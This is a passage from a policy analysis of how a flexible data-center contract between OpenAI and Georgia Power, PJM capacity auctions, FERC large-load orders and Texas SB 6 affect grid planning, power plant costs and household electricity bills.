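In a storm like this, a cut in computing has an advantage over a gas plant because it needs no fuel and has no pipes to freeze. If OpenAI could keep computing reduced for two days, the cut might be more dependable than some of the plants it replaced.

Such a long cut would not be very expensive. At the median revenue used earlier, losing 1,000 MW of computing for 48 hours would cost OpenAI about $44 million, and a storm this severe might come only once in several years. OpenAI would probably have to pause more training on the second day because delayed batch work would come due. But a contract that allowed a few very long cuts would be worth much more to Georgia Power than one that allowed many short ones.

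Georgia hasn't settled how to count these savings. Under the 2025 settlement, Georgia Power and the commission's staff will meet before 30 June 2027 to discuss how to model data centers in the study that sets the reserve margin. That deadline is only months before Project Camellia could start using power.

### What a 1,000 MW cut could save

The value of the power plants avoided is:

MW of cut × share credited × (1 + reserve margin) × cost per kilowatt of a new gas plant

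Lower demand also reduces the reserve capacity needed, so full credit would avoid 1,260 MW of capacity in Georgia's winter. The credit could range from a low of 25%, suggested by Britain's best result, to a high of 85%, suggested by Nevada's.

The cost per kilowatt is less certain. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame-duck Commission Sides with Georgia Power and Data Centers* (2025) puts the construction cost of Georgia Power's latest expansion at about $20 billion, or around $2,000 per kilowatt. This average is crude because the expansion also includes batteries and power from other companies. In testimony that the Alliance published, an expert witness in the case said the cost of the proposed combined-cycle plants had more than doubled since the 2025 plan, so the table also shows $3,000 per kilowatt.

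| | 25% credit | 85% credit | 100% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity avoided | 315 MW | 1,071 MW | 1,260 MW |
| Plant cost avoided at $2,000 per kW | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Plant cost avoided at $3,000 per kW | $0.9 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Capacity the full campus still needs | 3,717 MW | 2,961 MW | 2,772 MW |

Some planners would count the cut as a resource, like a power plant, instead of subtracting it from demand. They would then leave out the reserve margin, lowering all the savings by about a fifth. The Nevada result may already include the reserve margin, so 850 MW is a safer figure than 1,071 MW for the high case.

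The savings are also smaller if the cut in demand only postpones a plant. Delaying a $2.1 billion plant by three years is worth about $440 million at an 8% discount rate.

OpenAI's own costs matter too, because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a data center might buy the backup equipment that the utility avoided buying and use it for only a few hours a year. In the earlier example, enough batteries to cut demand by 1,000 MW for four hours cost $1 billion. At the 12% credit that four-hour batteries earned in the British study, they would avoid the need for only about 150 MW of new plants, worth $300 million at $2,000 per kilowatt.

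### Georgia Power's building plans

Georgia Power said in July that OpenAI's flexibility would let it "invest in fewer new generation resources to serve future growth". The claim is plausible, since even a 25% credit is worth a few hundred megawatts. But the announcement didn't specify how many megawatts the company would avoid or name a plant it would cancel or postpone.

Georgia Power had already won approval for its biggest expansion. On 19 December 2025, the Georgia PSC authorized 9,885 MW of new capacity, according to Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*. Capitol Beat's *Georgia Power wins approval for massive expansion* (2025) reported that the decision lets the company build five gas-fired plants and buy more power from other suppliers.

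A month earlier, the commission's staff had recommended building only about a third of the nearly 10 GW that Georgia Power requested, according to *Georgia’s Lame-Duck Utility Commission OKs Massive, Pricey Gas Buildout* (St. John, 2025). Staff then settled with the company for the full amount, even though the company had just lowered its forecast of data center demand.

The settlement addressed flexibility, but too late to affect the size of the expansion. Georgia Power agreed to discuss flexibility with large customers and report its recommendations within 120 days of the commission's order, according to Perkins Coie. Schwartz and Stenclik recommend instead that planners estimate how much flexibility they can get before deciding what to build.

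Georgia Power announced the OpenAI agreement in July 2026, seven months after the approval. Any saving from Project Camellia will therefore probably come from plants that Georgia Power hasn't yet proposed, unless the commission reopens its decision. The utility could also use the cut to serve more customers with the plants already approved. At the high credit, it could serve 850 MW of additional firm demand. That would reduce the capacity built per customer but not the total.

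The cut is small compared with the expansion: it would avoid the equivalent of 3% of the approved capacity at the low credit and 11% at the high credit. Serving the 2,200 MW of demand that stays firm takes 2,772 MW with the winter reserve, or 28% of the approved capacity.

Georgia Power could test its claim in its next long-term plan, due in 2028. Schwartz and Stenclik suggest running the planning model once with all large customers as firm load and once with their flexibility included. If the company did this for Project Camellia and published both results, the commission could see which plants the 1,000 MW replaces and would know the amount at issue in any dispute over who pays for the rest.

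## Do data centers raise or lower household bills?

A data center lowers other customers' bills if it pays the utility more than it costs to serve, and raises them if it pays less. In PJM, data centers have clearly raised costs. Georgia Power expects the opposite and has promised that large customers will keep a typical household's bill at least $15 a month lower from 2029 to 2031 than it would otherwise be. That is possible, but the company hasn't published its calculation, and very little of the saving seems to depend on OpenAI reducing its power use when the grid is strained.

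### How one data center can push bills either way

A utility has to pay for its power plants, lines and poles however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has $2 billion a year of these fixed costs and sells 20 million MWh a year. It has to charge $100 per MWh to cover them, so a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (1 MWh) a month pays $100 a month toward fixed costs, plus the cost of fuel.

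A new data center then starts using 5 million MWh a year, or about 570 MW around the clock, and pays $300 million a year toward fixed costs. If the utility has spare power plants, it may need to add only a substation and some lines, which cost $100 million a year. The other $200 million helps pay for equipment the utility already had, so the household's bill falls to $90.

If the utility has no spare plants, it has to build new ones, which usually cost more than old plants that customers have partly paid off. Suppose the data center now adds $500 million a year in costs and still pays $300 million. Other customers have to cover the remaining $200 million, and the household's bill rises to $110.

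The data center adds less cost if briefly cutting its power use lets the utility build less. The table uses an assumed saving of $150 million a year.

| Case | Yearly cost added | Data center pays | Household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | none | none | $100.00 |
| Spare plants available | $100 million | $300 million | $90.00 |
| New plants needed | $500 million | $300 million | $110.00 |
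| New plants, data center pays full cost | $500 million | $500 million | $100.00 |
| Flexible, low payment | $350 million | $300 million | $102.50 |
| Flexible, payment matches the lower cost | $350 million | $350 million | $100.00 |
| Flexible, payment stays at $500 million | $350 million | $500 million | $92.50 |

Households gain from flexibility only if the data center doesn't keep the whole saving through a lower price.

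### What happened to prices in other states

A 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. This fits the case where a grid has spare power plants and new customers help pay for equipment that already exists.

It's weaker evidence about the next few years, because many utilities had spare capacity during that period and have much less now. Cheap electricity also attracts large customers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth.

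Costs can also shift between customers without changing the average price. In the table's third case, the utility collects $2.5 billion for 25 million MWh, so the average is still $100 per MWh, but the household pays 10% more.

### What data centers added to costs in PJM

The price in PJM's capacity auctions was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024. For the year starting in June 2028, it is $325, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

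The July 2026 auction for that year cost $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), attributes $6.3 billion of this, or 38.2%, to data centers. It attributes $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, of the combined cost of the last four auctions to data centers.

The monitor gets these figures by comparing what the auctions cost with what they would have cost if PJM's demand forecast had left out existing and expected data centers. Including them raised the total cost of the previous auction by 65.5%, according to the 2025 annual report by Monitoring Analytics (2026).

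The effect is so large because every plant that wins in the auction gets the same price, including plants that owners paid off decades ago. PJM bought about 138,000 MW in July, so each extra $1 per megawatt per day costs customers about $50 million a year. A data center that needs 1,000 MW of capacity pays about $119 million a year at the current price. Even if it paid that bill in full, other customers would pay about $250 million a year more if its arrival raised the price by just $5 per megawatt per day, about twice what the data center itself pays.

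In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that didn't exist yet, Utility Dive reported. If those projects open late, existing customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

Consumer advocates from PJM's states and the monitor have asked PJM to postpone the auction planned for December 2026 until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argue that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

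The monitor also estimates that data centers accounted for $10.48 per MWh, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale power price in 2026 through July, according to Utility Dive (2026). That would add about $10.48 to the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. The estimate includes only capacity costs, so any effect of data centers on energy prices or transmission costs would be additional.

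The effect on a household could be smaller. PJM (2026) points out that customers don't pay the auction price for capacity that their supplier owns or bought earlier under a private contract. The monitor's totals also include what data centers themselves pay, and they leave out any contribution data centers make to the cost of local lines.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame for higher bills on PJM. They work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and say power bills in the region have risen about 20%. SemiAnalysis sells access to its version of the model, so it benefits if people distrust PJM's.

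Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's. Data centers increased demand, and PJM's rules determined how much the price rose. With a better auction, the same data centers might have cost everyone else much less, but without them the shortage would have been far smaller.

High prices should eventually attract new power plants, which would bring prices down, but so far this is happening slowly. New Jersey's report explains that investors are wary because they don't know how many data centers will open or how PJM will change its rules. The July auction bought too little capacity to meet PJM's target reserve margin of 20.6%, according to Power Magazine.

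Flexible data centers could lower the price for everyone in PJM, but a small amount of flexibility might not affect it at all right now. The July price was at the $325 cap that federal regulators had approved. Without the cap, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion, Utility Dive reported, which implies a price of nearly $590. If a few data centers offered cuts and the uncapped price fell to $500, customers would still pay $325, though the extra flexibility would make blackouts less likely.

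Demand response in the auction fell by 277 MW, to 7,365 MW, even though the price was more than 11 times as high as four years earlier.

### Why Georgia could have a different result

Georgia Power's rates are based on the cost of its own plants and the power it buys under contract, plus a profit, rather than on an auction price. A capacity shortage therefore doesn't sharply raise what customers pay for its old plants. New data centers raise costs mainly through the new plants and lines they need, and the utility can try to bill the data centers directly for those.

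This protects households from price spikes but exposes them to the risk that demand falls. Georgia customers may then have to keep paying for the plants for decades, whereas in PJM prices can drop in the next auction and plant owners lose money.

Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, said that growth is pushing rates up in many parts of the country but "that is not happening in Georgia", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. Current rates are weak evidence for her claim, though, because the company can't raise its base rates, which pay for plants, lines and most of its other costs, until the end of 2028. Customers won't see how most of the expansion affects their bills until 2029.

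Georgia Power's rates fell in June 2026, lowering a typical household's bill by $4.04 a month. The reduction came from separate charges for fuel and storm repairs, according to the company's *Georgia PSC approves plan to lower overall rates* (2026), so it isn't evidence that data centers are lowering bills.

### What Georgia Power has promised

The promise began with the settlement that allowed Georgia Power's major expansion in December 2025. The company agreed that large customers would provide at least $556 million a year from 2029 to 2031. Georgia Power's *Stipulated agreement reached to help keep electricity affordable* (2025) equates this with $8.50 a month for a typical household.

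In August 2026, the joint statement that cleared the OpenAI contract raised this to $15. Georgia Power now projects savings of about $950 million a year, or $2.847 billion over the three years, according to a company announcement in tED Magazine.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount from large customers | $556 million | About $950 million |
| Typical household, per month | $8.50 | $15 |
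| Typical household, per year | $102 | $180 |
| Years covered | 2029 to 2031 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Condition | None on the number of contracts | Enough contracts to cover the newly approved capacity |

The $950 million comes from Georgia Power's whole "portfolio of large-load contracts", according to the headline of its August announcement on Southern Company's website. The projection also includes future growth, so some customers may not have signed contracts yet.

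Georgia Power spokesman Matthew Kent said the yearly saving had risen from $102 to $180 "thanks to this contract with OpenAI", according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Power says OpenAI deal could save customers about $15 a month* (2026). Even if the contract explained the entire increase, it would account for $394 million a year, about 41% of the total. OpenAI's share could easily be smaller in 2029, when the campus will still be years from full size.

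The condition on the $15 may already be met. Utility Dive (2026) reported that Southern Company's chief executive, Chris Womack, told investors the OpenAI contract took the company about 1 GW beyond its recently approved capacity.

The promise puts some of Georgia Power's own money at risk. When the commissioners set rates for 2029, they will assume that large customers provide at least the promised amount. If the minimum were $950 million and data centers provided only $700 million, the company would absorb the $250 million difference that year. Robert Trokey, who directs the commission's electric unit, called this a "backstop", according to GPB (2025).

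The backstop lasts three years, but the power plants could run for 30 or more. A Georgia PSC notice overstated the backstop's effect by describing it as "preventing the possibility of stranded assets", meaning plants that customers pay for but no longer need. If data centers close in 2033, the backstop will already have ended. The other protections for early exits might help, but they also have gaps.

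### Lower than what?

Georgia Power calls the $15 "downward pressure". Kann and Swartz explain that this means base rates will be $15 lower than they otherwise would have been, not necessarily that customers will get a rate cut or a bill credit. For example, if a household pays $165 today and would have paid $185 in 2029, it would instead pay $170, which is still $5 more than today.

Georgia Power is less careful in its advertising. Its website tells customers that large energy users will "fund a discount" of about $180 a year, and that the company's growth plan will lower customers' bills. Most people would expect a discount to reduce their current bill.

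It also matters what Georgia Power is comparing bills with. In the earlier example, the household paid $110 when the data center covered only $300 million of the $500 million in costs it added. If the utility had built the same plants and received nothing from the data center, the household would have paid $125. The data center's payments therefore put $15 of downward pressure on the bill, but the bill is still $10 higher than it would have been without the data center.

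Nobody outside the review can rule out something similar in Georgia. The promise in Georgia PSC's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* depends on a minimum forecast of "incremental revenue" from large customers, but the order doesn't explain which costs, if any, Georgia Power subtracted to get that figure.

Georgia Power probably subtracted most of the cost of serving its large customers to get the $950 million it expects from all of them. The finished Project Camellia campus alone would use about 28 million MWh a year, so at a hypothetical price of $60 per MWh it would pay about $1.7 billion a year, far more than the $950 million.

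If so, the claim is plausible. Suppose Georgia Power's new data centers used 6,000 MW on average in 2030, or about 53 million MWh over the year. They would have to pay about $18 per MWh more than it costs to serve them. That's a large markup for electricity, but computing can earn about $913 per MWh, so AI companies could afford it. If the data centers grew more slowly and used 3,000 MW, the markup would have to be $36 per MWh.

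The promise also covers only base rates, and Georgia Power recovers its fuel costs through a separate charge. If new gas plants and data centers raised fuel costs, households could get the full $15 reduction in base rates but lose part of it to a higher fuel charge.

### Where the rest of the $950 million goes

Georgia Power has 2.8 million customers. If each saved $15 a month, the total would be $504 million a year, leaving $446 million of the $950 million. The 2.8 million includes businesses, so the total for households is probably smaller. For example, 2.4 million households would save $432 million a year.

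Businesses probably get most of the savings that don't go to households. At $15 per 1,000 kilowatt-hours (1 MWh), $950 million would cover about 63 million MWh a year. If 2.8 million homes each used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, they would account for about 34 million MWh. Shops, offices and factories could account for the other 30 million or so.

The earlier promise of $8.50 a month for 2.8 million customers comes to about $286 million a year, or 51% of the $556 million, compared with 53% now. Georgia Power seems to have kept roughly the same split between households and businesses when it raised the total.

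This is a guess, because Georgia Power hasn't explained how it will divide the revenue among customers. In the joint statement, which the Georgia Public Service Commission published, the company says the revenue will benefit all customers below 100 MW but gives a dollar amount only for the typical household. It also promised to file the minimum revenue for each year. That filing would be more useful if it also showed how much each group of customers will get.

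Households that use more electricity would probably save more. Kann and Swartz note that many use far more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, especially in summer. If the reduction applies equally to each kilowatt-hour, a home using 1,500 would save $22.50.

### Who pays for plants built for data centers

NRDC and its partners warned in their August letter that Georgia's usual way of dividing costs could leave households paying roughly half the cost of generation built for OpenAI, and small businesses paying part of the rest.

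The method is called 12 coincident peak, or 12 CP. For each month, the utility finds the hour when its total demand was highest and measures how much of that demand came from each class of customers, such as households or factories. It averages each class's 12 results, and each class pays for power plants in proportion to its average. The method doesn't distinguish between old plants and new ones, or between existing customers and those who made a new plant necessary.

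Suppose households and businesses each average 6,000 MW in the 12 peak hours, and the utility's plants cost $2.4 billion a year. Each class pays $1.2 billion. Then a 3,000 MW data center connects to the grid, and the utility builds new plants that cost another $1.2 billion a year. Total demand is now 15,000 MW and total cost is $3.6 billion.

| Case | Total plant cost | Assigned to households | Assigned to data center |
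|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | none |
| Data center as firm load | $3.6 billion | $1.44 billion | $720 million |
| Data center cuts 1,000 MW at each monthly peak, and the utility builds less | $3.2 billion | $1.37 billion | $457 million |
| Data center cuts 1,000 MW at each monthly peak, but the utility builds everything anyway | $3.6 billion | $1.54 billion | $514 million |

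With a firm data center, the method assigns households an extra $240 million a year, although they use no more electricity than before. The data center causes $1.2 billion of new costs, but the method assigns it only $720 million.

This supports the critics, but "roughly half" probably overstates the problem. In the example, households pay 40% of the cost of the new plants, or $480 million. The data center also takes over part of the cost of the old plants, which saves households $240 million, so their net increase is a fifth of the cost of the new plants. In Georgia, adding 3,200 MW to a winter peak of about 16,200 MW would reduce a 50% household share to about 42%.

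The table also shows that flexibility can raise household bills under this method. A data center that reduces its demand during 12 hours of the year pays a smaller share of the cost of every plant. If its cuts let the utility build fewer plants, households pay less than they would with a firm data center. If the utility doesn't trust the cuts and builds all the plants anyway, households pay about $100 million a year more than they would with a firm data center.

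Georgia Power's main answer to concerns about shifting costs is the minimum bill. Southern Company told investors in early 2026 that the bill is "designed to recover all of the costs introduced into the system", according to the letter from NRDC and its partners. Kann and Swartz reported that Greene told customers data centers are "paying more so families and small businesses can pay less".

A high enough minimum bill would solve the problem in the example. If the data center had to pay $1.2 billion instead of the $720 million assigned to it, the commissioners could use the extra $480 million to reduce everyone else's rates, and households would again pay $1.2 billion. Anything the data center paid above its $1.2 billion would benefit households.

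The minimum bill may not protect other customers if the new plants cost more than Georgia Power expected, because it can't change after the companies sign the contract. If the plants in the example cost an extra $100 million a year, the data center's normal charges would rise to about $740 million, still below its minimum of $1.2 billion. The data center would therefore pay nothing toward the overrun, and other customers could have to cover all of it.

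The commissioners could refuse to let Georgia Power charge customers for the overrun if they found that the company had managed the projects badly. But the December order prevents the company from asking for a higher approved cost until six months before a plant is due to open, when it will already have spent most of the money.

NRDC and its partners want the commission to consider a separate rate class for large customers, which would let regulators and the public see what data centers cost as a group and what they pay. Lucy Metz, an expert witness for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and the Sierra Club, argued in 2025 that large customers should pay the full cost they add, including the plants Georgia Power was asking to build. The groups' letter also mentioned the cost of gas pipelines, which a new plant may need and which a count of generation costs alone would miss.

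### How much of the benefit depends on power cuts

At least $8.50 of the $15 doesn't depend on OpenAI's flexibility, because Georgia Power promised it seven months before the companies announced their deal. The other $6.50 depends on signing enough contracts. The joint statement doesn't mention cutting demand, so Georgia Power would owe customers the same $15 even if it never asked Project Camellia to use less power.

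The cuts could still help Georgia Power keep its promise at a lower cost. The OpenAI contract exceeds the approved capacity by about 1 GW, the same amount the company can cut. If planners counted on the full reduction, Georgia Power might be able to serve all its large customers with the plants it already has approval to build. Otherwise, it would need more capacity at today's high prices.

The power plants avoided would have cost $0.6 billion to $3.8 billion, according to the earlier estimates. If customers pay about 10% of that each year, avoiding the plants would save them $60 million to $380 million a year. Georgia Power's figures imply that saving about $63 million a year lowers a typical household's bill by $1 a month, so the cuts in data center demand could lower it by roughly $1 to $6 a month.

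That range assumes smaller customers get the entire saving, which is unlikely. If Georgia Power builds those plants for OpenAI, the minimum bill is supposed to make OpenAI pay for them. Avoiding the plants would therefore mainly save OpenAI money, unless the contract makes it pay the same amount anyway. Since the minimum bill and any credit for the cuts are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the saving, if any, will reach households.

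The cuts would cost Georgia Power very little in lost sales. At $60 per MWh, the ten four-hour cuts a year in the earlier example would reduce its sales by $2.4 million. That is about 0.25% of the $950 million, or less than 4 cents a month for a typical household.

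## How are grid planning and connection rules changing for flexible data centers?

Most utilities and grid operators still plan as if a data center will draw full power whenever the grid is strained. OpenAI wants them to plan for less demand when a data center has agreed to cut its power use, and federal regulators are pushing grid operators in the same direction. In early December 2026, most of the federal changes were still proposals. Texas has gone further. A 2025 law lets its grid operator force large new data centers to cut their power use in an emergency.

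### What OpenAI is asking for

OpenAI wants utilities and regulators to account for a campus's flexibility when they forecast demand, decide what to build, and set the order and terms of grid connections.

Suppose a utility expects 5,000 MW of new data centers, all of which have agreed to cut their demand by 30% at the peak. If the utility includes those cuts in its forecast, peak demand rises by 3,500 MW instead of 5,000 MW, and the utility plans fewer power plants. It can't then also list the same 1,500 MW of cuts as a resource, because that would count them twice.

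The order in which utilities connect customers matters most for OpenAI's schedule. Utilities often study requests in the order they arrive, so a flexible campus that could connect without a new power line may wait behind one that needs it. Letting the flexible campus go first is fair to the others as long as it doesn't use up the grid capacity they were waiting for.

In its December 2025 filing with FERC, OpenAI argued that flexibility could free up capacity that "outdated peak-demand planning" keeps out of use. It asked for rules that allow flexible operation, account for generation and storage at the same site, and hold utilities to consistent timelines. In the four-page filing, OpenAI didn't propose a way to test whether a campus can reduce its demand as promised, or a penalty for failing to.

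OpenAI also asked FERC to align "cost responsibility with national infrastructure benefits". The filing doesn't explain this phrase, but it could mean that other customers should help pay for grid upgrades that benefit the whole country. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later promise to pay its own way.

### One request, studied two ways

Before a utility connects a large customer, its engineers run a connection study. They add the customer at full power to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. Then they remove one line, transformer or power plant at a time and check whether any of the remaining equipment would overload. The customer usually has to wait until the utility has fixed every problem the engineers find.

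In her paper for CSIS, Sharma Frank criticizes planners for assuming that all large customers draw full power at the same time. She also objects to planners adding a campus's own batteries and generators to the worst case instead of subtracting them.

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW in an area supplied by three transmission lines that can each carry 900 MW. Other customers there use 1,100 MW at the peak.

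If the data center is **studied as firm load**, the area would need 2,100 MW at the peak. Three lines can carry 2,700 MW, but if one fails, the other two can carry only 1,800 MW, 300 MW less than the area needs. The study therefore requires a fourth line, which takes six years to build.

A 300 MW battery at the campus could cover the shortfall for a few hours. But if the engineers assume the battery will be charging when demand peaks, they will treat the campus as a 1,300 MW customer and find a shortfall of 600 MW.

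If the campus is studied as curtailable, the engineers also check how often an overload could occur. The two remaining lines would overload only if other customers were using more than 800 MW, which might happen for 400 hours a year. The utility could offer the campus 700 MW of firm service and provide the other 300 MW on the condition that the campus cuts its use when needed.

The campus could make those cuts in advance, whenever other customers use more than 800 MW. If the average cut were 100 MW, the campus would lose 40,000 MWh a year, or about 0.5% of its energy.

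Alternatively, the campus could cut its demand only after a line fails. If each line had one short failure a year at a random time, a failure would happen during those 400 hours only about once every seven years. But when it did, each remaining line would carry up to 1,050 MW, 17% above its limit, and would heat up until the campus cut its demand.

| | Firm load | Cuts in advance | Cuts after a line fails |
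|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for full power | 6 years | 2 years, to build the campus | 2 years, to build the campus |
| Cuts | None | Up to 300 MW in 400 hours a year | Up to 300 MW, about once in seven years |
| New line before connecting | Yes | No | No |
| What the utility relies on | Its own equipment | A response to a forecast | A response within minutes |

Cutting only after a failure costs the campus almost nothing, but the utility has to trust it far more.

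The arrangement could end when the utility finishes the fourth line, or it could be permanent. A permanent arrangement saves the cost of the line but leaves the area with no spare capacity at the peak, so a company that later wanted to open a factory there might have to wait until the utility builds the line.

This study covers only the wires. The utility also needs enough power plants, which depends on how much capacity credit it gives the cuts.

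### What FERC has ordered

In October 2025, the Department of Energy told FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large loads. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or change them. It named five areas for reform, including new transmission services for flexible large loads and protection against shifting costs to other customers.

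In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC found that PJM's rules appear to be unjust or unduly discriminatory, partly because they lack a service for large customers that are "willing and able" to limit their use of the grid. FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

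These orders started a process, but they did not change any grid operator's rules, as the law firm Foley notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC can impose new rules itself only after proving that the existing ones are unlawful. It's usually quicker for the grid operator to propose acceptable rules of its own.

PJM and its transmission owners asked for more time to do that. On 14 August, FERC (2026) paused the case for 90 days and moved the deadline to 16 November.

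Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five grid operators have proposed major changes to how they connect large customers. PJM wants to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators focused on flexibility, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

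PJM could avoid some grid upgrades by studying new power plants and data centers together. If a 1,000 MW power plant and a 1,000 MW data center connect to the grid two substations apart, most of the power travels only a short distance. If PJM studied them separately, it might require long-distance lines for both.

The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large companies that buy electricity, had supported giving PJM more time but objected to the resulting plan. John Miller, its director of transmission policy, argues that the combined queue would slow down both power plants and customers (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). His concern is reasonable, because when one large project drops out of a shared study, the results can change for the others. Whether the plan is still an improvement depends on how reliably PJM can finish each review within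 a year.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on a proposal like PJM's, so it could decide in January 2027. If it asks PJM for more information, the 60-day period starts again.

PJM already has a partial model for flexible service. In December 2025, FERC told it to create new options for data centers located with power plants, which FERC (2026) describes in a follow-up order from June. Applied to the 1,000 MW request above, they would work roughly like this:

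- **Interim service:** the campus connects now and accepts cuts until the fourth line is ready. Then all its service becomes firm.
- **Firm contract demand:** the campus reserves 700 MW and agrees never to take more than that from the grid. It supplies the rest itself or goes without.
- **Non-firm contract demand:** the campus can take power when the grid has room, but PJM can interrupt it.

The June order to PJM calls for similar services for flexible campuses that aren't next to a power plant. SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, had already proposed a conditional service for large loads, which FERC approved in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

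Whether a data center's cut helps other customers can depend on how the rules treat a power plant next door. In an April brief, PJM (2026) argued that an interim customer shouldn't be able to use such a plant while PJM is curtailing that customer. Suppose a 500 MW campus sits next to a 500 MW plant. If the campus shuts down, the plant can send 500 MW to other customers. If the campus stops taking grid power but keeps using the plant, other customers get no extra power. A data center company could fairly reply that it built the plant to keep running during these hours.

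None of this applies to Project Camellia, because Georgia Power doesn't belong to a regional grid operator. FERC's orders also don't cover the main Texas grid. They matter more for the sites in Michigan and Wisconsin, which are in MISO, and for the 8 GW-IT campus in Ohio, which is in PJM. OpenAI hasn't publicly committed to a specific power cut at any of these sites, so federal rules could affect them more than the Grid Protectors Program does.

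### PJM's attempt to cut large users first

In July 2026, after its capacity auction fell short of its target, PJM said it would cut power to large users first during shortages. By August, it was also planning to buy capacity on an emergency basis and change its connection process, according to Patel (2026) in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

PJM planned to curtail large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. A company could avoid being curtailed first by adding as much supply as it used. This would have protected existing customers from a shortage they did little to cause.

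FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore can't enforce the July policy as it intended, although it can still order emergency cuts to prevent a wider blackout.

It is hard to say whether cutting power only to new data centers during a shortage is unfair discrimination. A new 500 MW data center strains the grid as much as an old 500 MW steel mill does. But the mill's owner has helped pay for the grid for decades, and PJM had enough power before the data centers arrived. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers account for 30 GW of that.

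The emergency purchase may also shrink by 91% before PJM buys anything. PJM originally wanted 6,800 MW, but Jefferies analysts said it might need only 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If PJM had bought the full amount early, customers might have paid for thousands of megawatts they didn't need.

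The Department of Energy wants PJM to track whether each large project opens, shrinks, falls behind or gets canceled, so that PJM can charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would also help PJM plan for flexibility, because it can't know how much demand a campus could cut in 2030 without knowing how much of it will be built by then.

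PJM is also trying to stop data centers from cutting their power without being asked. The July disconnection in Northern Virginia was the largest in PJM's history, at nearly 3.9 GW, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

PJM proposed rules on 16 November to keep large computing loads connected during disturbances. NERC, which had previously issued mostly advice, sent FERC a separate proposal that month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). If FERC approves these rules, a flexible campus in PJM will need equipment that can distinguish an instruction to cut power from a brief voltage dip, during which the campus should stay connected.

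### Texas and the Senate bill

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to sites with at least 75 MW of demand. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that allows their power to be cut when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers. If ERCOT has nearly run out of reserves, it can also require large customers with backup generators to run them or use less power.

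The law also requires ERCOT to create a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

To discourage speculative requests, the law makes developers pay at least $100,000 for an initial connection study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. It's already in force, but it leaves many details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

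The compulsory part of the law protects homes during an emergency, but it probably won't replace many new power plants. ERCOT can use it only when the grid is already close to blackouts, and planners are supposed to build enough capacity to prevent that. Georgia Power can call on Project Camellia to cut its power use in periods of high demand, so those cuts could replace some new capacity.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, connects power plants quickly by letting them join without paying for every upgrade they might need, then limiting their output when nearby lines are full. Some energy developers want ERCOT to treat data centers the same way.

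The Senate permitting bill would explicitly allow states to require data centers to accept limits on power use as a condition of grid service, Geman reports. The bill wasn't law when he wrote in November, and it wouldn't require any state to impose that condition.

States already regulate retail electricity service, so the bill's main effect would be to make their rules much harder to challenge in court. In its June orders, FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission rates, but in October it said PJM's curtailment plan intruded on the states' authority. Without the bill, a data center company that didn't want to accept power cuts could try to challenge state rules by exploiting the uncertainty over who is in charge.

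### Should power cuts be voluntary?

| Approach | Example | What the data center gets | When it has to cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | Project Camellia | Whatever it negotiates | When the contract allows | Covers only companies that agree |
| Faster connection | PJM's interim service | Power years earlier | Until upgrades are finished | Less reason to comply once connected |
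| Compulsory emergency cuts | Texas Senate Bill 6 | Nothing in return | When reserves have nearly run out | Too late to replace many power plants |
| Condition of service | States' option under the Senate bill | Permission to connect | Whenever the state decides | Companies may go elsewhere or build their own plants |

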